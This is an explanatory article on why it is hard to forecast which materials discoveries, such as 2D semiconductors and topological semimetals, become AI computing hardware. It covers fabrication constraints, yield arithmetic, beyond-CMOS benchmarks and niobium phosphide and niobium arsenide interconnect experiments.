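# Why it is hard to forecast which materials discoveries will become computing hardware

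## How a material becomes part of a computer

A computer processor is a piece of silicon that carries billions of electrical switches, called transistors, and the metal wiring that joins them. Manufacturers make almost all processors, including those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with a single family of production techniques known as CMOS. Charge moves more easily through germanium, gallium arsenide and indium phosphide than through silicon, and physicists keep finding other materials that seem able to compute faster or with less energy. Few of these materials have entered mainstream computers. In *Integrating Graphene into Semiconductor Fabrication Lines*, Neumaier, Pindl and Lemme (2019) attribute silicon's five decades of dominance to its being simpler and cheaper to produce and process than its rivals. A forecast about a new material therefore has to consider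 how the material would be manufactured as well as its physical properties.

### Where a new material could enter

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin GPU, for example, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, called dies, with up to 288 gigabytes of memory beside them.

A voltage on a transistor's gate controls whether current can flow from its source to its drain through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. Intel changed that insulator from silicon dioxide to a hafnium-based layer in 2007 (SemiAnalysis, *The Future of the Transistor*), but nobody has yet replaced the silicon channel in mainstream processors. *Process integration and future outlook of 2D transistors* (O'Brien, Naylor and colleagues at Intel, 2023) makes the case for "2D" semiconductors,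 which are sheets a few atoms thick of materials such as molybdenum disulfide. Silicon conducts worse as it gets thinner, but these sheets largely avoid that problem. Six of them also fit in the height of four silicon channels, so each needs to carry only two thirds as much current as a silicon channel.

The interconnect is the wiring above the transistors. It was aluminium until 1997, when IBM announced a switch to copper, which has about 40% less resistance, according to IBM Research's *The path to 1 nanometer chips and beyond*. But copper wires become more resistive as they shrink. Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment, says that an AI processor contains hundreds of miles of copper wiring in more than twenty layers, and that wiring accounts for up to 80% of the delay and power use in advanced AI processors.

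Most of an accelerator's memory sits outside the processor dies. Vels (2026), in *How Samsung is laying the foundation for the next generation AI*, describes the usual type, high-bandwidth memory, as chips stacked vertically so that many data paths can run at once. A new memory material could go into those stacks or into a layer of memory on top of the processor's transistors.

Optical links carry data between machines as light. According to NVIDIA (2025), the optical network uses 10% as much power as computing, and the modules that convert signals to and from light use 40 megawatts in an AI data centre with 100,000 servers, compared with 2.3 megawatts in a traditional cloud centre of the same size. These modules usually plug into the front of a network switch. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production with 4x Fewer Lasers* explains a newer design, in which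 the optical parts sit right next to the switching chip. NVIDIA now has such switches in full production.

The last step is packaging, which joins dies and memory into one unit on a shared base. Some processors now combine ten or more chips, occasionally twenty, and former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger estimated that packaging could eventually make up half of a chip product's value, as reported in NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*.

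Equipment is already in place at each of these points. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Interconnects Approach Tipping Point*, Zsolt Tokei of imec, a Belgian chip research centre, notes that all the wiring tools in logic factories are built for copper, so any change there "can only be gradual".

### From an effect to a product

A discovery usually begins as a measurement on a small, exceptionally clean sample, and the first difficulty is getting the same behaviour from material that can be made in quantity. Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, is the standard example. SemiAnalysis gives a mobility (how readily electrons move in an electric field) of 200,000 cm²/Vs for flakes peeled from graphite, and often well under 10,000 for films grown from vapour. Neumaier and colleagues cite grown samples with mobilities above 100,000, but the method behind the best of them works on pieces about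 a tenth of a millimetre across.

To turn the material into a single device, engineers must attach metal to it, and resistance where the two meet can cancel the material's advantage. O'Brien and colleagues call this contact resistance the "Achilles heel" of 2D materials. A good device can also lose to a competing one. The Computer History Museum's *Timeline* lists the tunnel diode, a fast switch of the 1950s, among many celebrated breakthroughs that other technologies overtook.

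A small circuit needs devices that behave alike, and this was difficult to achieve with the tunnel transistor, according to experts whom Morgan (2023) interviewed for *Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment*. In simulations, it had switched faster and used less energy, which made it a leading candidate to succeed CMOS. Real devices showed only small improvements, because the tunnelling current depends on very precise control of the material, which is expensive.

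The next step is integration, which means making the material work inside an existing production process. For carbon nanotube transistors, 2D transistors and one other candidate, Morgan's experts thought a demonstration on an older CMOS process would cost on the order of $100 million. They thought showing that the technology could be sold would cost closer to $1 billion, mostly because measuring variability and yield would require production equipment for 300 mm wafers, the silicon discs on which the industry makes its chips. These figures are preliminary and come from seven interviews.

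A pilot line runs the whole process on production-type equipment at small scale, which exposes problems that researchers can ignore in a laboratory. When researchers took graphene transistors to a 200 mm silicon pilot line, the impurity of the graphene became "a severe roadblock" (*Going Ballistic*, 2015). University prototyping facilities are unlikely to support the full production flows that lead from a demonstration to a commercial product, according to NNCTA's *Semiconductors*, a 2023 assessment for US policymakers.

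Volume production adds requirements for production speed and price. Panaman (2025), who works for a materials supplier, writes in *Bridging the lab-to-fab gap accelerates semiconductor innovation and commercialization* that laboratory staff can tune a process over days or weeks, whereas a factory needs results in seconds. By the time a new material reaches volume production, the silicon product it was meant to beat has improved too. The material can therefore fail even if it has met every target set for it at the start.

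Real histories are less orderly than this sequence. Many of Morgan's experts found a similar stage model too simple and offered counterexamples. An article co-written by SemiAnalysis and a company that sells tools for handling 2D materials recommends using these materials first in sensors and radio switches made on older production lines, which tolerate more defects, and later in leading-edge chips.

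### What the factory demands

Chipmakers build chips from the bottom up. They form the transistors first, heating the wafer to about 1000 °C, and then add the wiring at much lower temperatures to avoid damaging the finished layers below. A material therefore has to withstand high heat if it is added with the transistors, or be processed at low temperatures if it is added with the wiring.

The usual temperature limit for this later stage is roughly 400 °C, though this is a rule of thumb. *Optimization and Benchmarking of Monolithically Stackable Gain Cell Memory for Last-Level Cache* (2025) uses that figure, while Neumaier and colleagues give about 450 °C, or in some cases as little as 150 °C. In *Back-End-Of-Line Integration of 2-Terminal Ferroelectric Hafnia Synaptic Weights on Commercial CMOS Process* (2026), researchers heated finished chips to 500 °C to crystallise a memory layer. They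 found less than 2% change in the maximum current of the longer transistors they tested, and no measurable rise in leakage. They had deliberately picked an old, robust 180-nanometre process, so their result is weak evidence about the chips in an AI accelerator.

Good films of 2D semiconductors often grow above 600 °C, which is hotter than a partly built chip can withstand. According to *LAB-to-FAB Transition of 2D FETs*, imec grows films elsewhere at up to 1000 °C and transfers them to the chip, while Intel grows them in place at 300–400 °C with specially chosen ingredients. Transfer tends to leave polymer residue and tears. Growing in place is difficult because the surfaces in the wiring layers are not crystalline, so a crystal such as gallium arsenide has nothing to align with. Heat also rules out materials that melt too soon. Bismuth makes good contacts to 2D transistors but melts at 271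 °C, so O'Brien and colleagues prefer antimony.

Contamination rules are strictest near the transistors because copper, gold and silver atoms move easily through silicon and trap charge in it. Graphene is commonly grown on copper, and *Residual Metallic Contamination of Transferred Chemical Vapor Deposited Graphene* (2015) reports 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ metal atoms per square centimetre on the transferred film, whatever the transfer and cleaning method. That is about one metal atom for every 40 to 400 carbon atoms. This may not matter in the upper layers of a chip, among the copper wires, but closer to the transistors the metal can spoil the silicon and spread through shared tools to other products.

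The material must also cover a whole wafer evenly. Imec reported 2D films on 300 mm wafers in 2017, but a film made of many small crystals has boundaries at random places, and transistors that straddle a boundary differ from those that do not. *Post-Moore two-dimensional integrated electronics for angstrom-nodes* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 6-inch single-crystal films as a critical step, but these have a quarter of the area of a production wafer. Single crystals have defects too. One high-quality molybdenum disulfide film in the same review has 2.9 × 10¹² defects per square centimetre. At that density, a channel 10 nanometres long and 20 wide would contain about six defects on average, but some channels would have three and others nine, so the transistors would differ slightly.

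Finally, devices made with the material undergo lifetime tests. Neumaier and colleagues put the required life at several years for consumer electronics and more than twenty for cars. Engineers cannot wait that long, so they run the devices at higher temperature and voltage than normal and extrapolate. This works only if they know how the devices fail, and learning that takes years for a new material.

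### A hundred billion transistors

Yield is the share of finished chips that work, and simple arithmetic shows why it separates a laboratory result from a product. Suppose a chip has *N* transistors, each fails independently with probability *p*, and the chip needs all of them. The expected number of faults is *N* × *p*, and the chance of a chip with no fault at all is close to e^(−*Np*). For *N* = 100 billion:

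| Failure rate per transistor | Expected faults per chip | Chips without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 100,000 | practically none |
| one in a billion | 100 | practically none |
| one in 100 billion | 1 | 37% |
| one in a trillion | 0.1 | 90% |

A failure rate of one in a million transistors is excellent for a small demonstration. At that rate, a circuit of 864 transistors, as many as an early plastic circuit had in 2000, would work more than 999 times in 1,000.

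Real chips can tolerate more faults than the formula implies, because designers include spare memory cells and switch off faulty blocks. But at a failure rate of one in a million, Rubin would have about 336,000 faults, an average of 1,500 in each of its 224 processing blocks, and no block would be free of faults.

Demonstrating the required reliability is as hard as achieving it. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below *p*, a laboratory has to test about 3/*p* devices and see no failures. For a rate of one in a trillion, that means testing three trillion transistors, the number in thirty complete chips. A paper that reports a thousand working devices shows only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand.

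### Lag and hit rate

A material's lag is the number of years from a stated start, such as first publication, to a stated end, such as the first product made in volume. The hit rate is the share of a defined set of discoveries that ever reach a defined kind of product.

How long silicon took to become computing hardware depends on which events mark the start and end. According to the Computer History Museum, Russell Ohl discovered the p-n junction, the basis of early transistors, in silicon in the 1940s. Morris Tanenbaum made the first silicon transistor at Bell Labs in the 1950s, and Texas Instruments marketed the first commercial ones in the same decade. The first commercial metal-oxide chip, the ancestor of today's processors, followed in the 1960s. The lag was a few years at most from Tanenbaum's transistor to the first sales, but about two decades from Ohl's junction to the metal-oxide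 chip. It was longer still if measured to the point when CMOS became the dominant technology, because poor performance held CMOS back at first.

Development times can differ without contradicting each other because they measure different periods, and companies naturally quote the shorter ones. Reichmanis, in *The Chemistry Innovation Process*, reports that Lucent took a switch made of tiny movable silicon mirrors from concept to market in 18 months. She adds that the idea of using such machines in optical networks dated from around 1990 and drew on thirty years of integrated-circuit research. In an interview that StatNano (2022) reposted, Sri Samavedam of imec says the industry usually needs about 20 years to take a concept from demonstration to introduction into manufacturing.

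Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. Graphene is a hit if a commercial sensor is enough and a miss if the product must be a processor. The choice of discoveries affects the rate too. A list of materials that reached a pilot line will show a far higher rate than a list of everything physicists once called promising.

### Four families of candidates

Topological materials have an electron structure that guarantees conducting states at their surface or edge. Some, called topological semimetals, also conduct in their interior. Researchers are studying the topological semimetal niobium arsenide as a replacement for copper in the thinnest wires, where the surface makes up much of the wire.

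Quantum matter is a loose term for materials whose useful behaviour comes from collective or topological quantum effects. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough, are the best-known example and the closest to factory production. *Advances in Josephson Junction Materials and Processes Toward Practical Quantum Computing* (2025) describes production processes that make superconducting devices on 300 mm wafers but compromise on crystal quality and line width.

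Exciton-polaritons, or polaritons for short, are mixtures of light and an electronic excitation inside a material. Two beams of light normally pass through each other without effect, but polaritons interact, which lets one light signal switch another.

Organic semiconductors are carbon-based molecules or polymers with controllable conductivity. Manufacturers can print or deposit them at low temperature, even on plastic, so they can be added to a chip without exceeding its heat limit. However, many would not survive later steps at 400 °C.

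The families overlap. A Majorana zero mode, for example, is both topological and superconducting. It is a predicted state at the end of a superconducting wire, and physicists hope to use it to store quantum information. Similarly, some organic films host polaritons. Anyone calculating a success rate for each family has to choose one family for such cases or count them twice.

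## Calculations made before a working device exists

The first evidence about a proposed switch is usually a calculation. Theorists estimate the switch's speed and energy use from the physics it would use, then compare them with those of a CMOS transistor. In 2010 the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, an industry research programme, compared the devices it was studying this way, but each research group supplied its own numbers, and the groups' assumptions sometimes differed widely. In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2012), Nikonov and Young applied one set of equations to thirteen proposed devices and two types of CMOS transistor. They printed the equations and parameters, so a reader can check the results by hand.

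### From one switch to an adder

The first step is to describe each device with a few numbers. For a transistor, these are the supply voltage *V*, the current *I* when it is on, and the capacitance *C*, which determines how much charge the gate needs to switch the transistor. For high-performance CMOS, Nikonov and Young used 0.73 volts and about 0.108 milliamperes, based on the chip industry's 2011 roadmap projections for 2018. For tunnel transistors, they used simulated values. They assumed the same 15-nanometre feature size and the best available gate insulator for every device.

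The switching time and energy are then

*t* = *CV* / *I*  and  *E* = *CV*²

Dividing the charge to be moved, *CV*, by the current gives the time. The CMOS transistor has a capacitance of about 37 attofarads (10⁻¹⁸ farads), which gives a time of 0.25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and an energy of 20 attojoules. The short wire to the next gate adds another 0.18 picoseconds and 20 attojoules.

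Spin-based devices store a bit as the direction of a small magnet, so they need different equations. In the most favourable version, a voltage strains a neighbouring material and the strain turns the magnet. Switching this way uses 1.4 attojoules, a fourteenth of what the CMOS transistor uses, but takes nearly 300 picoseconds, about 1,200 times as long.

Nikonov and Young scaled their device figures up to logic gates using multipliers they chose to match circuit simulations. A CMOS NAND gate, which combines two input bits into one, takes 0.38 picoseconds and uses 52 attojoules. A circuit that adds one pair of bits takes seven times as long, about 2.6 picoseconds. A 32-bit adder has 32 of these circuits in a row, and each needs the carry from the one before, so the complete adder takes 84 picoseconds. It uses 2.48 femtojoules (2,480 attojoules). To estimate the adder's area, they counted the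 wires across each gate's layout and added 50% at each of three levels to leave room for wiring. The result was 63 square micrometres.

### The energy-delay product

A designer can usually save energy by running a circuit more slowly, so a comparison has to consider both energy and speed. The energy-delay product is the energy of an operation multiplied by the time it takes, and lower values are better. *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor* (2025) explains that including time penalises slow devices more heavily than energy alone would. For the CMOS adder, the product is 2.48 × 84, or 208 femtojoule-picoseconds. The table shows Nikonov and Young's results for this adder and four others, with the products calculated from their figures.

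| Adder made from | Area (µm²) | Delay (ps) | Energy (fJ) | Energy × delay (fJ·ps) | Additions per second per cm², with a 10-watt limit (10¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance CMOS | 63.0 | 84 | 2.48 | 208 | 4.0 |
| Tunnel transistor, two semiconductors | 84.0 | 138 | 0.59 | 81 | 8.6 |
| Tunnel transistor, one semiconductor | 84.0 | 1,378 | 0.15 | 207 | 0.9 |
| Spin-wave device | 2.1 | 12,084 | 0.26 | 3,140 | 4.0 |
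| All-spin logic | 2.1 | 26,261 | 20.78 | 546,000 | 0.5 |

The one-semiconductor tunnel transistor has the same energy-delay product as CMOS because it is 16 times slower but uses a sixteenth of the energy. All-spin logic, which sends electrons with aligned spins from one magnet to the next, is about 2,600 times worse than CMOS by the same measure.

The ranking changes in the last column, which counts additions when the chip may give off no more than 10 watts per square centimetre, a limit Nikonov and Young chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Without the limit, CMOS would perform 18.8 × 10¹⁵ additions per second, more than twice as many as the better tunnel transistor, but it would give off 46.5 watts per square centimetre. With the limit, that tunnel transistor is the only one of the thirteen devices to beat high-performance CMOS. The spin-wave device, which sends ripples of magnetisation along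 a wire, almost ties with CMOS because its adder is so small, even though its energy-delay product is 15 times worse.

### Later benchmarks

Pan and Naeemi (2017), in *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*, updated the comparison for a 32-bit arithmetic unit. The previous round, in 2015, had found only a few devices that might beat CMOS on the energy-delay product and put spin-based devices orders of magnitude behind. In the update, spin-based devices still generally took more time and energy than charge-based ones.

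The estimated performance of some devices changed greatly between the two rounds, although nobody had built a better one. The original design for all-spin logic fell further behind when the model included electrons losing their spin direction along the wire. A more realistic model of a graphene switch cut the estimated ratio between its on and off currents tenfold. Estimates for several tunnel transistors improved, partly because of better simulations. For one type, Pan and Naeemi kept the best of 15 simulated versions, a choice that tends to favour versions whose errors make them look better than they are.

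Pan and Naeemi also tested the devices in a circuit that recalls stored patterns, a simple kind of neural network. Spin-based devices did much better there than on an adder, and some could outperform CMOS. A single magnet can add up many inputs, whereas a charge-based design needs an amplifier for each artificial neuron and each connection. Spin devices therefore did poorly on the adder partly because adders suit CMOS. Researchers have since begun testing designs on AI workloads. *Mapping emerging logic and memory solutions to large language models* compares memory designs that use ferroelectric transistors with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

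IRDS's *Beyond CMOS* (2023), a chapter of the chip industry's shared technology roadmap, reaches a similar conclusion about conventional logic. Tunnelling devices have a limited advantage over the CMOS projected for the 5-nanometre generation, and most other devices are worse in energy, delay or both. The chapter forecasts that CMOS will remain the main basis for chips in the coming years. It also notes that most of the figures come from simulations of devices that nobody had built, so they are only a "snapshot in time".

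Results for 2D semiconductors and carbon nanotubes are mixed. *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors* (2026) estimates an upper bound on performance by leaving out parasitics, the unwanted resistance and capacitance around a transistor. Even without them, a molybdenum disulfide transistor was slower than the IRDS target for the 1.5-nanometre generation. A nanotube transistor was much faster than the molybdenum disulfide one. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) reviews simulations in which simple 2D circuits switched more slowly than advanced silicon and usually used more power. In other simulations, vertically stacked 2D transistors cut delay by more than 50% and packed ten times as densely as silicon nanosheets, the type of transistor in the newest processors. But silicon transistors can be stacked too, so that gain is not due to the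 2D material alone.

### How far CMOS can still improve

Physics sets a floor under the energy of ordinary computing. Erasing one bit releases at least *k*T ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. This is Landauer's limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Each time it switches, the CMOS transistor in Nikonov and Young's benchmark uses almost 7,000 times Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit. No practical switch can run at the limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Nikonov and Young require an energy barrier of 60 *k*T, about 87 times the limit, for a magnet to hold its state with the power off.

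Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how close real chips could come. They were partly interested in whether energy costs would eventually limit the training of AI models. In their model, the energy of one arithmetic operation is

*E* = *QN* + *cLNV*²

The first term covers *N* transistor switches that use energy *Q* each. The second covers the same number of wires, with capacitance *c* per metre, average length *L* and voltage *V*. They assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per operation at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each, wires 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They allowed for wire capacitance up to ten times lower than today's, although it had barely changed between 2007 and 2022. (They give Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but their range for *Q* comes from earlier studies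 and does not depend on that figure.)

Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. If a sixteen-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, as Ho and colleagues assume, CMOS could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100. The range within one standard deviation is wide, from about 40 to 1,000 times. GPUs released since 2023 have already achieved some of this improvement.

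Switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. At those values, a new switch that used no energy would save only about half the total, unless it also let the wires run at a lower voltage.

The estimate covers only digital CMOS chips that represent bits as electric charge, lose the stored energy as heat at every switch, and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes carbon nanotubes, optical links, computing inside memory, and "reversible" circuits that recover energy, any of which could in principle pass the ceiling. The estimate is also generous to CMOS, because it mainly counts wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the much longer connections to external memory.

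### What the equations leave out

Nikonov and Young's equations include a separate term for contact resistance only for the graphene switch. In *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues at imec (2026) compared stacked 2D transistors with stacked silicon ones and included both contact resistance and parasitic capacitance, which strongly limited the expected gains. The 2D transistors could not be placed closer together than the silicon ones because their contacts need as much room.

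The equations also treat all devices of one type as identical. In a real processor, each step has to allow time for the slowest path, so variation between transistors lengthens the delay even when the average transistor is as fast as predicted. Nikonov and Young named tunnel transistors the leading option among electronic devices, but Morgan's experts described these switches as hard to make alike.

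Nikonov and Young did not include manufacturing cost. The closest substitute is area, but for spin-based devices they left out the area of the transistors that would drive the magnets.

A device can appear in the comparison even when nobody knows whether its central effect occurs at room temperature. The BisFET, a proposed graphene switch, would rely on electrons and holes (missing electrons) pairing up and condensing into a single quantum state. The original proposal predicted that this would happen above room temperature, but later calculations put the temperature far below 1 kelvin. Nikonov and Young mentioned the dispute but still benchmarked the device at 300 kelvins. In 2023 the IRDS still listed room-temperature condensation as a challenge for 2029–2037.

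Small changes to an input can also decide the result. Nikonov and Young assumed that some magnets could switch at 10 millivolts, and noted that 100 millivolts would raise the energy tenfold. *Solid-state transcapacitor* (Mathuriya, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2026), which Nikonov co-wrote, proposes a switch that controls a capacitor instead of a current, and describes a path to using one-hundredth of the energy of CMOS. The team's experiments show that stress changes how barium titanate stores charge, and that two such capacitors can invert a signal when the stress comes from outside. The team has not yet demonstrated the complete switch. The paper's equations give an energy saving of 19 to 329 times, and a speed between 15 times faster than CMOS and four times slower, depending on the voltage and time that the material needs to switch.

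The simple equations may overestimate silicon's performance as well. *Would Magnonic Circuits Outperform CMOS Counterparts?* (2022) reports a detailed simulation of a 32-bit adder on a 7-nanometre process. The adder used 2.67 femtojoules, close to Nikonov and Young's figure, but took 1.03 nanoseconds, 12 times as long as theirs. The comparison is only rough because the two adders have different designs.

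### The moving baseline

A new device has to beat the silicon of the year it launches, and silicon keeps improving. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU energy efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that rate, CMOS would cancel out a tenfold efficiency advantage in nine years. Samavedam says the industry usually needs 20 years to bring a concept into manufacturing, and in that time efficiency would rise about 170-fold.

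That calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because some of the past gains came from better chip design, which a chip made with a new switch could also use. Silicon may also slow down, because a 170-fold gain would use up most of the room for improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024), in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, expect progress to slow but not to stop soon. According to IRDS figures reproduced in *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025), the delay of a high-performance transistor should fall from 1.06 picoseconds in 2025 to 0.86 in 2031, and only to 0.84 by 2037. A rival to silicon may therefore have to match slower improvement in speed than in density, which silicon can still increase through stacking.

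Estimates of silicon's limits can be wrong too. In simulations that Xi and colleagues present, silicon channels 4.5 nanometres thick stop meeting the current target when the gate is shorter than about 12 nanometres, while a single layer of molybdenum disulfide works with gates as short as about 4 nanometres. But Intel has already made silicon transistors with gates shorter than 10 nanometres by thinning the channel to about 2 nanometres.

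Some comparisons use a baseline that is already out of date. *Magnetic Field-Mediated Superconducting Logic* (2026) compares a superconducting adder, counter and small processor with CMOS versions designed for a 130-nanometre process. The design files for that process are open source, but it is many generations older than the processes used to make AI chips, so outperforming it would be little evidence of an advantage over AI hardware.

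### Benchmarks as a filter

Benchmarkers can answer much of this criticism by pointing to their purpose. Nikonov and Young wanted to help researchers concentrate on the most promising devices, and wrote that they were not trying to predict which would succeed in circuits. They thought it "presumptuous" to expect accuracy better than a factor of two at such an early stage, though they hoped that comparisons between devices would be more reliable than the absolute figures. IRDS (2024) similarly says its Beyond CMOS chapter aims to survey and assess new devices and identify the obstacles they face. Topological transistors were added to that chapter in 2024 (Haworth, 2024, *Topological transistors added to IEEE International Roadmap*), but their inclusion is not a forecast that they will reach a product.

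This defence is reasonable, and it means a bad result is usually more informative than a good one. If a device loses to CMOS in a calculation that assumes perfect contacts and no variation, it will probably lose by more once someone builds it. The main exception is a device tested on the wrong circuit. *Robust and programmable logic-in-memory devices exploiting skyrmion confinement and channeling* (2022), for example, describes logic that uses skyrmions, tiny whirls of magnetisation. This logic needs 10 to 100 times as much energy per operation as a CMOS adder, but its designers expect to save energy by computing where the data is stored, which an adder benchmark cannot test.

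Benchmarks can also set targets for research. *Would Magnonic Circuits Outperform CMOS Counterparts?* calculates the maximum power that each converter between electrical signals and spin waves could use if spin-wave adders were to match the energy use of the 7-nanometre CMOS adder. Experimenters can test converters against that limit. Even if the converters met this limit, the spin-wave adders would take 12 to 24 nanoseconds, compared with about one for CMOS.

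IRDS estimates that an accelerator made with a non-CMOS technology would need to perform about ten times better than a CMOS version to be commercially worthwhile. The best of Nikonov and Young's thirteen devices by energy-delay product, a tunnel transistor made from a graphene ribbon, was 2.7 times better than high-performance CMOS.

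## Laboratory tests of topological materials in wiring and memory

Measurements on real samples can replace some of the assumptions in a benchmark. Researchers have tested topological materials for two uses in ordinary computers, as wires and as a layer that writes magnetic memory. The first use is simpler to judge because a wire only has to carry current.

### Copper's size effect

An electron in copper travels an average of 39 nm between collisions, a distance called its mean free path. In wires thinner than this, it also collides often with the surfaces and with the boundaries between crystal grains. *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (Maeng and Lee, 2026) reports that these collisions make copper about ten times as resistive in a wire 10 nm wide as in a thick piece.

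Copper also needs a barrier layer to stop its atoms from spreading into the surrounding insulator, and a liner to help the copper stick. These layers do not shrink with the wire. If together they are 2 nm thick on the sides and bottom of a square trench, copper fills 72% of a trench 20 nm wide, but only 48% of one 10 nm wide.

The resistance of a wire is

*R* = *ρL* / *A*

where *L* is its length, *A* is its cross-sectional area and *ρ* is the resistivity of the material. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance even if *ρ* stays the same. In copper *ρ* rises too.

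### Why a surface could help

In the surface states of a topological semimetal, an electron's direction of motion depends on its spin. Non-magnetic obstacles therefore cannot easily turn it back, as UA.News' *Stanford nanowires reduce resistance as they narrow* explains. As a wire made of this material gets thinner, its surface carries a larger share of the current. If electrons move more easily along the surface than through the interior, the resistivity falls.

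For a square wire of width *d*, a simple model adds the two contributions:

*ρ* = 1 / (*σ* + *k*/*d*)

Here *σ* is the conductivity of the interior and *k* represents conduction along the surface. The table applies this model to niobium arsenide, with a bulk resistivity of 35 µΩ·cm (micro-ohm-centimetres) and *k* set to match a measured 9.7 µΩ·cm at 40 nm. For copper it uses 1.7 × (1 + 90/*d*) µΩ·cm, with *d* in nanometres. This rough curve reaches ten times the bulk value at 10 nm and leaves out copper's barrier layer.

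| Width (nm) | Copper resistivity (µΩ·cm) | Niobium arsenide resistivity (µΩ·cm) | Copper, ohms per µm of wire | Niobium arsenide, ohms per µm of wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 17.1 | 3 | 17 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 35 | 61 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 234 | 141 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 3.1 | 1,700 | 306 |

In this model, the semimetal conducts better than copper in wires narrower than about 27 nm. In wider wires it conducts worse because its interior is a poor conductor, so it could replace copper only in the thinnest wires. Its resistance still rises as the wire shrinks, but more slowly than copper's. The values below 40 nm are extrapolations that assume the surface conducts equally well at every width.

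### Niobium phosphide films and ribbons

Khan, Ramdas and colleagues (2024) tested films of niobium phosphide. Their paper, *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, appeared in *Science* in January 2025. They deposited the films at 400 °C by sputtering, in which ions knock atoms off a target and onto the sample. Each film lay between a "seed" layer of niobium, usually on sapphire, and a protective cap of silicon nitride.

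At room temperature, the combined resistivity of the niobium phosphide and niobium layers fell from about 200 µΩ·cm when the niobium phosphide was 80 nm thick to about 51 µΩ·cm when it was 1.5 nm thick. Khan and colleagues then subtracted the current through the niobium, which they had measured in separate films. This gave a resistivity of 34 µΩ·cm for the thinnest niobium phosphide, about half that of a bulk crystal. Ordinary metals of similar thickness typically have a resistivity of about 100 µΩ·cm.

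The subtraction matters because the seed was 4 nm thick, and the published figures imply that it carried about 60% of the current in the thinnest sample. As a check, the team put copper on the same seed. The copper's resistivity rose as the copper got thinner, both before and after the subtraction, so the niobium seed alone did not produce the trend. But a chipmaker who used this structure would get a layer 5.5 nm thick with a resistivity of 51 µΩ·cm, unless the seed could be thinner. With a 1.4 nm seed, the niobium phosphide conducted less well, which the team attributed to strain.

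The films were mostly amorphous, with crystals a few nanometres across. This makes them more practical than earlier topological conductors, which usually needed good crystals and temperatures above 600 °C. The trend also appeared on silicon coated with silicon dioxide, a more realistic base for a chip than sapphire.

A wire is narrow as well as thin, so the Stanford group next cut its films into ribbons 5–6 nm wide and about 1.5 nm thick. The group reported in *Nature* in late 2026 that the narrowest ribbons had a resistivity of 18 µΩ·cm at room temperature, about half that of the 1.5 nm film. First author Haotian Su says in IT-Online's *Nanoscale wires could make computer chips more efficient* (2026) that conduction along the surfaces and edges was surprisingly insensitive to roughness and oxidation.

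A wire with this resistivity and a cross-section of about 9 square nanometres has a resistance of 20,000 ohms per micrometre, so it would suit only very short connections. UA.News reports that the wires carried more than 400 million amperes per square centimetre before failing, compared with about 100 million for copper. In a ribbon this small, 400 million amperes per square centimetre is only 36 microamperes, a third of the current that Nikonov and Young assumed for a high-performance transistor.

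The ribbons still sat on niobium, with sapphire below it. According to *Учёные создали проводники из фосфида ниобия шириной всего 6 нм* (2026), a Russian news report, the team needs to thin or remove the niobium to determine the properties of niobium phosphide itself. Senior author Eric Pop told IT-Online, "We didn't come up with a better copper right away".

### Niobium arsenide and cobalt silicide wires

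The resistivity of 9.7 µΩ·cm in the table comes from Cheon, Kiani and colleagues (2025), in *Surface-dominant transport in Weyl semimetal NbAs nanowires for next-generation interconnects*, a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2026. They pressed niobium arsenide for three hours into a mould with pores 40 nm across, at 700 °C and about 2,000 times atmospheric pressure. They then dissolved the mould in acid, which left single-crystal wires, typically 2–3 micrometres long.

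The wires' average resistivity at room temperature was 9.7 ± 1.6 µΩ·cm, three to four times lower than that of the best bulk crystals. It was also lower than that of ruthenium or cobalt wires of the same size, but not lower than that of the best copper lines. The true resistivity could be up to 35% lower than measured, because the wires were probably thinner than the pores.

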